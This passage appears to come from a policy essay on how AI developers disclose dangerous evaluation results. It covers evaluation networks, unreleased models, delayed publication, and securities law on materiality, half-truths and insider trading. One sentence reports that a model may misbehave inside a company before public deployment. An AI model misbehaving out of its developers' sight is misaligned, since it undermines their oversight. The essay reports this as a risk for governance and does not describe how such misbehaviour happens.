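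Few channels exist for such warnings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but it has refocused on the science of evaluation, and its July guidance covers how to test models. Its members already share methods, so it would be a natural place to share bad results too, if the American government allowed it.

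### A model that never comes out

If a developer cancels a release because of a bad result, customers need no warning, but the danger may remain. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that staff can misuse a model inside the company and that the model itself may misbehave there. It mainly recommends that developers publish their policies on dangerous abilities, including those of non-public models, rather than disclose everything, because full disclosure can sometimes weaken security.

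Publishing the finding could also punish a developer for doing the right thing by cancelling a release. If it still faces headlines about a "virus model", the next developer may test less thoroughly, as METR feared. The schedule therefore gives a developer that holds back its model a year before publication. The public version could also leave out the developer's name, as UK AISI did when it published results for five models in 2024. That would be wrong if the model were on sale, because buyers would need the name to decide whether to buy it, but this model is not on sale. Researchers and legislators would still learn that a model of roughly this size can have such an ability, and other developers could test for it.

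### When investors must be told

Each early reader in the schedule learns something that could move a share price. US securities law does not require a company to publish every important fact as soon as it learns it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. A half-truth does breach it if the omitted fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to a start-up raising money from a fund.

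To decide whether a possible event is material, courts weigh its probability against its size. If a finding has a 30% chance of leading a company to cancel a product that should bring in $2 billion this year, the expected loss is $600 million. That is 20% of annual revenue for a company with $3 billion in revenue and 0.15% for one with $400 billion. The smaller company would struggle to argue that the finding is immaterial, while the larger one might well succeed, though courts apply no fixed percentage.

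Two drug cases from 2016 show what a company can tell investors while withholding a regulator's concerns. Sanofi had expressed optimism about a multiple sclerosis drug without revealing that the FDA had criticised the design of its trials. A federal appeals court dismissed the investors' claims, partly because experienced investors know that regulators raise such doubts. Arena Pharmaceuticals told investors that its animal studies supported the safety of an obesity drug, although it knew the FDA was worried about tumours in rats. Another appeals court let that suit go ahead. By this reasoning, a developer with a bad result could probably say "we still hope to release the model this year", but could not safely say "outside testers confirmed that our safeguards hold" when removing them costs $150.

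A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the company had described security failures as only a possibility after finding one in its Google+ social network. A developer runs the same risk if it warns shareholders that its safeguards "could" fail after an evaluator has shown that they do.

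Since 2023, listed companies in the United States have had four business days to report a cyberattack on their systems once they decide it is material. This rule wouldn't apply to the invented model, because a bad test result is not an attack. But a useful exception in the rule lets the Attorney General, though not the company itself, delay a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

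People who receive a finding early must not trade on it or pass it to someone who will. This rule has explicitly covered members of Congress and federal employees since 2012. Anthropic does not want its evaluators to own shares in the company they test. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge. Early recipients may also be tempted to trade shares in companies other than the developer. The maker of the file-transfer program, for example, may be listed too, and its shares could fall further than the developer's.

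EU law is stricter about silence. A company with shares listed there must publish inside information as soon as possible. It may wait only if publication would harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the matter secret, and its silence doesn't contradict what it last told the market. If rumours about the biology result got out on day 12, the developer might have to make an announcement long before day 83. It could tell investors that an evaluation had gone badly and might delay the release, without mentioning the virus, the retraining method or the name of the file-transfer program.
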